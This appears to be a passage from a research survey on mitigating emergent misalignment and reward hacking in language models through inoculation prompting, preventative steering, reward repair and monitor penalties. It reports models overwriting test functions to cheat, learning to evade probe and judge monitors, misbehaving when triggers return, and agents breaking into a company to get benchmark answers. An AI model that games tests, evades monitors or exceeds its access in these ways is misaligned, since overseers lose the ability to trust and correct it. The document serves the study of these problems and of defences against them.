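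In concurrent work that Dubiński and colleagues cite, Riché and Warncke call this link conditionalization and argue that it can affect every trait in the training data, including those a developer wants to keep. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and in capital letters, and the developer wanted only the French. With a single fixed inoculation prompt, the model lost nearly all the French in ordinary use along with the capitals. Fixed prompts unrelated to either trait, such as a fact about the planet Venus, also suppressed learned traits in several settings, though not in all.

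Rewording the inoculation prompt from one example to the next makes it harder for the model to depend on a particular phrase. In the French experiment, this restored the wanted trait and still kept the model from writing in capitals. In most of the other settings, the unwanted trait came back too. Riché and Warncke still think that genuine inoculation explains most of the effect where the method succeeds. But comparing an inoculated model with an ordinary one can overstate the method's benefit, because the inoculated model's prompts change more between training and testing.

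Two later studies suggest that a developer cannot prevent this by avoiding the exact words of the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for a quarantined environment in several differently phrased training prompts. On test prompts similar to the training data, the misalignment score was 0.21 by default, but it rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for a quarantine. Negating the training prompt often still produced misaligned behavior.

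*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produce just before the model answers. Prompts that brought a suppressed behavior back tended to produce activations close to those of the inoculated training context. Similarity in activations predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning. Comparing activations might help developers search for prompts that trigger the behavior, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

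### Loosening the tie to the training prompt

One possible improvement is to train the model on its own answers. An answer the model writes while following the inoculation prompt is already probable under that prompt, so the gap should be small. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 6,000 trivia questions and a prompt asking for obviously incorrect answers. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had written and another on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. When they asked both copies the usual questions about other subjects, with the inoculation prompt restored, the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the copy trained on Qwen's. Prompts similar to the inoculation prompt, or opposite in meaning, no longer produced any misalignment in the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers.

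The remaining 11.6% may partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. A model trained on exactly what it would have written anyway would hardly change, so they discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a" so that the model had something to learn. In a similar test, using the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

Including a model's written reasoning in the training data may also help, since the reasoning can explain why a wrong answer is appropriate, for instance because the user wants to play a game. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong trivia answers and restored the inoculation prompt at test time. Misaligned answers fell from 18.4% in the earlier experiment without reasoning to 3.1% when the training data included it. However, the rate was already 6.3% when the answers came from a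 model that had reasoned first, but with the reasoning removed. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the explanation itself, perhaps the answers or their format.

Both findings are relevant to Anthropic's report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these conditions explain part of the reduction. They also suggest that reward hacking is easier to inoculate against than a Nazi persona, because the model associates it less strongly with malice. Their experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much conditional misalignment remains after reinforcement learning.

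A developer could also train against the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from an inoculated model and collects its good answers to prompts without the inoculation instruction. It then restores the instruction and trains the model to give those answers. This targets a known prompt, so it is unclear how well the training covers triggers that nobody has anticipated.

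If every example carries the inoculation prompt, training never pairs the wanted behavior with an ordinary prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with stratified inoculation, which needs a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In a run with 10,000 training positions, 500 such examples would each appear five times, filling 2,500 positions. They would carry varied prompts that do not request the unwanted trait, including some that forbid it. The other 7,500 positions would hold mixed examples with the inoculation prompt.

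Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on six combinations of model and trait, with models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all six, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, the models showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples five times while giving every example the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts contributed something beyond the repetition. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three experiments with harmful advice. Across varied prompts, the models still showed more of the unwanted trait than models trained entirely on clean examples.

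Stratified inoculation still requires a filter, but the developer only has to find a few examples that are certainly clean and can leave doubtful ones in the inoculated group. Wrongly giving clean examples the inoculation prompt did little harm, while wrongly labelling mixed examples as clean did substantial harm. Repeating the clean examples made even a set equal to 1% of the training examples useful. With a repeated 5% set, the unwanted trait appeared about as rarely as it did when 25% or 50% of the training examples were distinct clean ones without repetition.

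The inoculation prompt can still bring out the unwanted trait after training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by replacing some of the inoculated training answers with clean ones. The trait weakened roughly in proportion, so replacing half the answers removed about half of it. They also trained models to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt contained a particular password. A company could then delete the password from incoming messages, though the behavior would still be in the weights.

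*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests whether inoculation prompting still works on models whose developers curated the pretraining data to encourage good conduct. It compares two such models with one pretrained on unfiltered data, all with 6.9 billion parameters. Across the three models, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. The two methods did not interfere with each other, but curated pretraining alone seems to have made little difference to emergent misalignment, since the starting rates were so similar.

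The same experiments are the best evidence against the claim that inoculation only hides behavior. Prompts that elicited the unwanted trait protected better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had simply learned to misbehave whenever it saw the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all the protection. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that the protection can fail badly, so developers would have to test it in each case, with prompts that resemble both the training data and the inoculation prompt.

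### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

To write an inoculation prompt, a developer has to know what the data teaches, which is especially difficult with subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues repeated the number-sequence experiment on GPT-4.1, with a love of owls as the hidden trait, and the share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Inoculation prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one that told the model to hate owls, but a prompt about loving birds in general did not. A developer would therefore have had to guess the animal from lists of numbers.

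Inoculation prompting may fail when the unwanted behavior is complicated, even if developers know what it is. Simple requests for reward hacking failed to prevent broader misalignment when the training data contained subtle hacks, in which plausible code special-cased the tests only after its main method failed. A long prompt with a worked example, adapted from the instructions that had generated the data, succeeded. Such a prompt specifies so much of the answer that it may also reduce what the model learns in general.

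In other cases the developer can describe the trait, but the model does not produce it when asked. Riché and colleagues ran three experiments with traits that prompts elicit only weakly. They found that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general misalignment often had little effect on the original model, probably because it refused harmful requests. After trying ten rewordings, they got the strongest response by asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". According to the gap formula, a model that refuses the prompt still has most of the behavior to learn. Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters are small sets of added weights that produce the trait during training. Neither these adapters nor steering vectors depend on the model following an instruction.

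## Preventative steering, or adding the unwanted feature during training

Preventative steering uses a steering vector in place of an inoculation prompt, and the developer likewise leaves it out when people use the model.

### One vector with two uses

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the method and an automated way to find the vectors. The developer supplies a trait's name and a short description, and the software writes opposing instructions and collects the model's answers under each. A second model scores the answers so the developer can discard any that didn't follow the instructions. The persona vector for a layer is the difference between that layer's mean activations for the two remaining sets of answers.

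This procedure requires a model that will show the trait at least once. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) could not get an evil vector from Qwen3-4B, because the scoring model rated none of its 1,000 answers as evil. Nearly all were refusals, and a vector computed from them gave no protection. The researchers instead ran Qwen3-4B on evil answers from a larger Qwen model, which produced a vector that worked.

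A developer can subtract a trait's vector while the trained model runs, or add it during training only. Anthropic's researchers compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, or inventing facts. They built training datasets that cause these traits, including one with wrong answers to mathematics problems that caused all three. Subtracting the vector while the trained models ran reversed the changes but lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding it during training limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. A likely reason is that subtraction disturbs every answer the trained model gives, while a model trained with preventative steering runs without intervention.

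In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) confirmed the benefit on other data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Adding an evil vector during training reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6%. Computing the vector took less than an hour on one GPU.

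The vector also reduced what the models learned about the training subject. Harmful answers to new medical questions fell from 52% to 30%, and in a 32-billion-parameter model from 64% to 3%. Few developers would object to this drop, but it shows that the vector can block more than the spread of misbehavior to other subjects. The vector did not similarly reduce learning on harmless tasks. After training on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the steered model answered 49% correctly, compared with 42% for an unsteered one.

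Preventative steering worked much worse in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. In supervised training the example answers are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. A model that writes badly under the vector produces few correct answers for the reward to strengthen, which would explain why the reward collapsed during these runs. With an evil inoculation prompt instead of a vector, accuracy still reached 91%. The experiment used only 1,000 training problems, and a more careful choice of vector or strength might do better.

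### Learning new facts

A new fact and an invented one are much alike to a model in training, because neither matches anything it has learned. Training on new facts may therefore teach the model those facts or a general tendency to state things it is unsure of. Members of the persona vector team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. They turned each fact into 20 questions and answers and fine-tuned the model on them.

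They then found the strength at which each use of the hallucination vector brought hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100:

| Training and steering | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then subtraction at strength 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering at strength 1.25 | 79% |

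Subtraction removed more than half of what the model had learned and substantially lowered its MMLU score. It probably suppressed the model's tendency to state unfamiliar facts, whether true or invented. Preventative steering left MMLU almost unchanged but still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, a substantial loss for a developer who is training the model mainly to teach it those facts.

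The researchers also tried preventative steering on data without errors. When the model trained on correct medical answers, steering with the hallucination and sycophancy vectors lowered those traits to nearly zero, below their levels in the original model, and MMLU scores hardly changed. In a preliminary test with the evil vector, the rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering. Adding a vector unnecessarily may therefore do little harm, at least by these measures.

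### Changes in refusals

MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at a single layer. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89–100% of the time.

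The table compares fine-tuning without the vector to fine-tuning with it at strength 3, the highest tested. Harmful compliance is the share of requests the model carried out from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Trait and model | Trait remaining at strength 3 | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
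| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector lowered harmful compliance by 39 to 85 points but reduced hallucination much less. Most of the drop in compliance came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. As the strength increased, coherence stayed level or rose slightly and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points, so a developer checking only those two measures would have missed the change in refusals.

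Steering may have reduced compliance with harmful requests largely by preventing damage from the training data. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful requests far more often than those trained on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had probably weakened their refusals. Hallucinating and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model should decline, which may be why one vector affects both. The researchers did not test whether the steered models also refused more harmless requests, so the lower compliance could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

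The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on HarmBench ended where it began, but compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, compliance rose on HarmBench and fell on XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors while the models ran, and the traits fell below 6% in almost every case. We can't conclude from this that subtraction suppresses traits better, because they subtracted the vectors from the original models, in which the traits appeared only 4–34% of the time, but added them while training models on data that raised those rates to 89% or more. A fair comparison would subtract the vectors from the fine-tuned models, as Anthropic's researchers did. Nor can we compare how much the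 two methods change refusals, because Tang and colleagues measured refusals only for preventative steering.

The remaining hallucination seems to conflict with the experiment on new facts, where preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level. The data or the number of layers steered could explain the difference. The new facts were true and raised hallucination only as a side effect, while Tang and colleagues used data meant to cause it. The earlier researchers also steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one. Grant and colleagues also steered a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B while training on data full of hallucinations, and the hallucination score fell only from 99 to 86, even at high strength. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' result and suggests that steering one layer is not enough against such data. To separate the two explanations, someone would have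 to repeat the experiment on the same data with every layer steered.

### Steering compared with inoculation prompting

Anthropic has suggested that preventative steering can be seen as a variant of inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods, mostly by training Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 openly evil answers, and found important differences.

To compare the two methods fairly at similar strengths, the researchers rewrote all the evil answers in capital letters and treated the capitals as a harmless skill that a good defense should let the model learn. They chose a steering strength of 2 and a set of three inoculation prompts, one drawn at random for each example, because each setting preserved about half of the capitalization. At these settings, the evil score fell from 92 out of 100 to 38 with steering and 32 with prompts. Raising the steering strength to 9 or using a single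 fixed prompt nearly eliminated both the evil and the capitals. Neither method reliably separated the bad trait from a harmless one in the same examples, a side effect that a test like MMLU would not detect.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on other models, choosing the closest available match on capitalization for each:

| Model | Evil score without a defense | With preventative steering | With inoculation prompts |
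|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

Prompts did far better on two of the four models, but the matching was rough. On Llama, 97% of the steered model's text was in capitals, compared with 83% of the prompted model's, so the steering was gentler in that comparison.

Steering and prompting differed most clearly in models that already had the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 92 and trained it further on the same evil answers. Compared with further training without a defense, steering lowered the score by 61 points, while the three prompts lowered it by less than one. In a milder model that started at 34, steering brought the score down to 2, while single fixed prompts brought it down to about 26 on average.

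A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model needs a reading of 5 along the trait's direction to fit the training answers, and it starts at 1. If the developer adds ε to the reading during training, the model fits the answers when its own reading is 5 − ε. With no steering, its reading rises to 5. With ε = 4 it stays at 1, and with ε = 6 it falls to −1. A model that starts at 5 would end at the same values, because training removes the excess that the vector creates. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the final evil score depended mainly on the steering strength and hardly at all on whether the model was evil to begin with. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, gives a model that already has the trait little to correct, because its answers fit the training data with or without the prompt.

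The researchers looked for this push in the gradients by measuring the cosine between the evil vector and **g**, the change in an activation that would reduce the training error fastest. The cosine is positive when training pushes toward evil and negative when it pushes away. Its values are small because activations have thousands of dimensions. Before training on the evil answers, the average cosine was +0.012. It fell to +0.002 with the inoculation prompts, so the push nearly disappeared, and to −0.021 with the steering vector, so the push reversed.

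The researchers also changed the gradients directly, without steering or prompting. After one pass through the data, forcing the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from evil lowered the evil score from 90 to 0.5. Forcing it toward evil while training on harmless answers raised the score from 0 to 98, though many of the answers became incoherent. The direction of this component can therefore determine whether the model learns the trait, but it doesn't fully explain why preventative steering or inoculation prompting works. Deleting the component during preventative steering raised the evil score from 24 to 43, still well below the 90 reached without either defense. Deleting it during inoculation prompting made no difference.

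If a prompt or vector works by closing the gap between the model and the training answers, it should lower the training error. The prompts reduced the average error per token on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36. The steering vector lowered it slightly at strengths up to 1 but raised it to 3.97 at the main setting of 2, and protection kept improving as the error rose.

The error and the gradient are mathematically connected. If L is the total error and the vector enters with strength ε at every token t, then

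dL/dε = −Σₜ **g**ₜ · **v**

While training still pushes toward the trait, the sum is positive and adding more of the vector lowers the error. The push is zero where the error is lowest. Beyond that point, adding more raises the error and training pushes away from the trait. In the example with the target of 5, these cases are ε < 4, ε = 4 and ε > 4. The method is harder in practice than this example suggests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the error was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but even a strength of 1 only reduced the evil score to 63, so real protection required a strength above 1.

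Measuring the sign of the gradient before training takes little compute and gives some warning that preventative steering will fail. The sign correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that a sycophancy vector would do little against evil. It also predicted that the hallucination vector would fail in Qwen3-4B, where inoculation prompts still worked. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector reversed the gradient and still gave little protection, so a favorable sign doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

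### Misbehavior tied to the training context

An inoculation prompt can become a trigger that brings the misbehavior back. A steering vector adds no words to the training prompts, so it might leave fewer triggers. Another group tested this by training Qwen3-32B on 6,000 deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, once with an inoculation prompt and once with an evil vector. Both methods removed all the emergent misalignment measured with the usual eight questions. The researchers then tested both models with the inoculation prompt added back, and separately with the instructions used to extract the vector. In both tests, the steered model gave fewer misaligned answers on average than the inoculated model.

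Restoring the inoculation prompt is a harder test for the model that trained with it, since the steered model never saw that prompt. The matching test for the steered model is to add its vector again. The researchers found little misalignment when they did this, but the vector also produced little in the original model and in one trained without a defense. Ordinary training on the wrong answers had made only 2.6% of answers misaligned, so a difference would be hard to measure with eight questions. Steering also left less conditional sycophancy than inoculation prompting in a small Gemma model, but the two methods did about equally well in a Mistral model trained on reward hacks when the inoculation prompt was restored. These tests mostly used prompts that ask for the trait or resemble the inoculation prompt, so they provide little evidence about unexpected triggers, such as the fishing trip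 that set off the model trained on poisoned recipes.

Grant and colleagues found signs that steering also ties behavior to the training context. They had trained and tested their models with the same short system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33 to 5, while the undefended model's fell by only about 7 points. Most of the evil that remained after steering therefore depended on the training context. A developer who tested only with a new system prompt would have concluded that the defense was almost perfect.

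Vectors can be combined in ways that are hard to express in a prompt. The group that tested for triggers trained a Mistral model on mathematics answers in equal parts Spanish, French and German. Adding a Spanish vector during training suppressed Spanish but left more French than German. Also subtracting a tenth of a German vector evened out French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector alone made the model learn more Spanish. Training with an instruction never to speak Spanish, however, made it learn less, much as telling a model to hate owls had protected it from learning to love them.

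Inoculation prompting has the advantage of not adding anything to the activations. If a developer trains a model with an evil vector and later uses the same vector to check it for evil, the training has already affected the measurement. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, the steered model scored lower along the evil vector than the original model but still gave some evil answers.

### Why removing a direction can work like adding it

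Casademunt and colleagues' method, CAFT, projects unwanted directions out of the activations during training, while preventative steering adds an unwanted direction. Both can prevent the same misbehavior, which is strange, especially since subtracting a persona direction during training made misalignment worse in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments.

Part of the answer is that a reading of zero is not necessarily neutral. The developers of persona vectors noticed that a well-behaved model's activations can start with a negative reading along the evil direction. Projection sets the reading to zero, which in that case raises it. Grant and colleagues' measurements give an idea of the size. On evil training text, the original Qwen2.5-7B had an average reading of −22.9 along the evil vector, scaled to length one. Projecting that vector out of an activation with this reading gives

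**h′** = **h** − (−22.9)**v** = **h** + 22.9**v**

So the projection would move the activation toward evil, as preventative steering does. Subtracting the vector would lower the reading even further. If the reading had started out positive, projection would have moved the activation away from evil.

Projection also blocks the gradient along the removed direction, whereas adding a fixed vector does not. The CAFT researchers tested the change in activations and the blocked gradient separately on their Qwen and Mistral models. They first changed the activations exactly as CAFT does but let the gradient through, which worked almost as well as CAFT in one model and not at all in the other. They then blocked only the gradient and left the activations unchanged, which recovered most of the benefit in the model where the first version had failed. CAFT therefore seems to act like preventative steering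 in some models and mainly by blocking what training can change in others. The researchers could not say what determines which effect dominates.

When Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, with no other defense, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. They blocked a single direction chosen before training, while the CAFT researchers blocked several found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Blocking the gradient can help only if training would have used the blocked directions. Preventative steering may depend less on choosing those directions, because any vector that produces the trait shown in the training answers can supply it, even if ordinary training would have produced it along another direction.

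## Changing what the reward pays for

Preventative steering worked poorly in reinforcement learning, but there developers can change the reward, which is often the source of the misbehavior. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them, and each successful cheat makes it more likely to cheat again.

### Three changes called fixing the reward

Developers can repair the task or the grader so that cheating gets no more reward than any other failed attempt. For example, if the model's code can overwrite the function that runs the tests, the developer can move that function somewhere the code cannot reach. This removes the training cause of the cheating, but only for loopholes the developer knows about.

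Alternatively, the developer leaves the loophole open and adds a monitor to detect cheating. The monitor may be a language model judge or a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained. The developer then either penalizes the flagged answers or excludes them from training (called screening). Cheating that the monitor misses still earns reward.

The developer can also subtract a score for an unwanted concept from the reward of every answer:

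r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the answer shows the concept, and λ sets the weight on s. The score s may come from a judge or from a feature's activity. Subtracting λs cancels an unwanted reward only if s is high when the answer receives that reward and low otherwise.

*IR³* (2026) splits an estimated reward into a clean part and a part that rewards hacking. Developers can then train on the clean part alone, which removes the incentive to cheat, or subtract a multiple of the hacking part, which penalizes cheating. One version of the second option raises that multiple automatically whenever hacking exceeds a set level.

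### What a cheat earns

A real training setup shows how these changes differ. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests, which earned the full 3.5. When cheating began to spread, honest attempts passed the tests about 35% of the time, so they earned an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points.

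Suppose a monitor flags a share d of cheats and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs P points. The average rewards are then

cheating: 3.5 − dP  
honest attempt: 1.55 − fP

With a penalty of 3 points, the results are:

| Remedy | Cheating | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Penalty, monitor flags 90% of cheats and 10% of honest attempts | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Penalty, same monitor after the model learns cheats it flags only 50% of the time | 2.00 | 1.25 |
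| Penalty, monitor flags 70% of cheats and 30% of honest attempts | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Repaired grader | 0.50 | 1.55 |

If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, it has to catch more than 75% of cheats for honest attempts to get more reward on average. With a repaired grader, a cheat gets a reward of 0.5 whether or not anyone notices it, so the model gains nothing by hiding it.

Even in the second row, training can still strengthen cheating. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. On a problem too hard for the model, honest attempts earn about 0.5, so cheats that average 0.8 still score higher. To prevent this, the penalty P must satisfy 3.5 − dP < 0.5, or P > 3/d, which is about 3.3 when the monitor catches 90% of cheats (d = 0.9). Aria Wong's earlier study, *Steering RL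 Training*, describes a run that failed in this way. The penalty equaled the reward for correct code and the monitor was 90% accurate, but the model still learned to cheat from the few cheats that got through.

These averages treat the monitor's errors as random, but real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of cheating. Under the tilt formula, a penalty P divides the weight of detectable cheats by exp(P/β) and leaves the weight of undetectable ones unchanged. With P = 3 and β = 1, the divisor is about 20. If the monitor would have missed 10% of the starting model's cheats, it will miss about 69% of the cheats that remain after training. Cheating may fall overall, but the developer will see a larger drop than the real one.

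Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a condition for when concealment pays. Let v be the reward for an unpenalized cheat, p the probability that a detected cheat forfeits it, and c the cost of concealment. If the monitor detects open cheating with probability d₀ and concealed cheating with probability d_K, the advantage of concealment is

v · p · (d₀ − d_K) − c

A model gains from concealing a cheat when the expected penalty it avoids is larger than what it loses by concealing. Removing the reward for cheating sets v to zero, which leaves only the loss. Hochberg also considers rewarding the model for reporting instead of cheating. When concealed cheating loses the model little and is hard to detect, the reward for reporting has to be almost as large as the reward for completing the task.

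*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies a similar analysis to an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. If breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than following it, training favors treating the rule as an obstacle. More training can then make a model less safe, because the model gets better at evading the monitor. Baum expects better monitors to help but not to remove this incentive.

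### When cheating leads to wider misalignment

Reward hacking can also change a model's behavior outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic primed a large model to exploit loopholes in its training tasks. Learning to do so made the model misaligned more broadly, and it even sabotaged research. Wong and colleagues caution that priming a model to cheat may affect how well such results carry over to models that discover cheating on their own.

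*Steering RL Training* reports that penalizing cheating was effective against this broader misalignment when the monitor had access to the true labels. Inoculation prompting achieved the 75–90% reduction mentioned earlier even though the model kept cheating. An accurate penalty stops the model from learning to cheat, while inoculation weakens the link between cheating and malice.

*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* explains that link by treating training as evidence about what kind of character the model is. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability on a good character, 9% on an evil one and 1% on a harmless cheater. If the good character cheats 1% of the time and the other two cheat half the time, a single cheat raises the probability of the evil character from 9% to 76%. If an instruction permits cheating and the good character also cheats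 half the time, that probability stays at 9%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why permission could matter so much. The post proposes adding stories about harmless cheaters to pretraining data, so that the harmless cheater starts with a higher probability.

The post also notes that Anthropic's inoculated models retained some misalignment and still cheated in use. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 as another example, since that model cheated on impossible tasks even though Anthropic had probably inoculated it. According to a report covered in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), cheating has since become much rarer in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

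Baum argues that later safety training may not correct the misalignment if the model can tell that training from ordinary tasks, because the model can learn to respect the rules in safety training and ignore them elsewhere. That would be another case of conditional misalignment, with the type of task as the cue.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation compared

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares remedies on Qwen3-4B in coding and medical settings. The best performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase cheating. *Steering RL Training* gives the coding results in detail.

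Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its answers. The prompt named the function that ran the tests but did not say that the model could overwrite it. In every run without a remedy, the model discovered the loophole, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. After training, the models cheated in 79% of their answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests. Models trained with the loophole closed, which amounts to repairing the grader, hardly ever cheated.

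Wong then left the loophole open and used a perfect monitor, which checked each answer against the true tests. Cheating stayed near 0% with a penalty but rose to 0.9% with screening, because the model still learned the related habit of overwriting the tests while also solving the problem. Both versions learned to program better than the models trained without the loophole. This surprised Wong, who suggests that cheating may go along with poor reasoning, or that models attempt something similar even without a loophole.

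Developers rarely have a perfect monitor. The main results with imperfect ones, each from three training runs, were:

- With a probe that was 80% accurate during training, a penalty kept cheating at 0%. With screening, one run learned to cheat.
- A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse than the probe. Cheating averaged 15% with a penalty because one run learned to cheat.
- A language model judge was only about 50% accurate during training but still caught 85–95% of cheats. It gave some protection with a penalty, but two of the three screening runs learned to cheat.

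Screening fails partly because it shrinks the training batch. If the monitor discards half the answers, any cheats that slip through have more influence on the next training step. Penalties can discourage good code, because GRPO gives each answer a single score and the monitor flags some answers wrongly. At similar monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. Under both methods, more accurate monitors were associated with better programming performance, with correlations of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties.

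Inoculation prompting gave weaker and less predictable protection. Once Wong removed the prompt, some inoculated models seldom cheated, while others cheated almost every time. The most protective prompt told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also harmed programming performance the most. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result, because Wong measured cheating itself and Anthropic measured its spread to other behavior.

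*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task. Penalties, inoculation and removing cheats from the earlier fine-tuning data all kept cheating below 20%, but only penalties and cleaned data preserved performance on the real task. With cleaned data, cheating stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, so the earlier examples seem to have given the model its tendency to cheat. Penalties also reduced cheating on unfamiliar problems. As the penalty increased, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one programming test and from 14% to 3% on another.

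### Models that learn to evade the monitor

Wong and colleagues later repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps. This time, the model learned to cheat in most runs with a probe or judge penalty. They had trained the new probe on examples of other kinds of misbehavior, rather than on cheats on similar problems as in the earlier experiment. When they trained a probe on cheats from the same task, it suppressed cheating again. In practice, such a probe is available only after the model has cheated at least once.

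The probes failed in two stages. First, the model adopted kinds of cheating that the probes had never been able to recognize. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probes scored the same text lower than they would have with the original model's activations. The penalty reached the model only through the reward, so training can distort a feature without computing a gradient through the probe.

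Judges failed because of how the model presented its cheats. Without a monitor, 5% of cheats included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% with a judge. The share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was somewhat less likely to catch cheats with these additions. Its accuracy fell by 43% in the runs the researchers examined, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Checking a finished model with a different judge may therefore miss the same cheats.

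To isolate the effect of evasion, the researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which the model cannot learn to exploit. These monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The four real monitors had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones usually remained more effective during it. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

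A stronger penalty does not solve the problem by itself. When the penalty was small relative to the rest of the reward, the model learned to cheat despite it. Larger penalties reduced cheating but moved the activations further from what the probe could recognize. The researchers also tried subtracting a multiple of the probe's score from the reward (r − λs). At the highest weight, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers, because the model had learned to lower its probe score instead of solving problems. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations, though the model could still cheat in ways the probe had never recognized.

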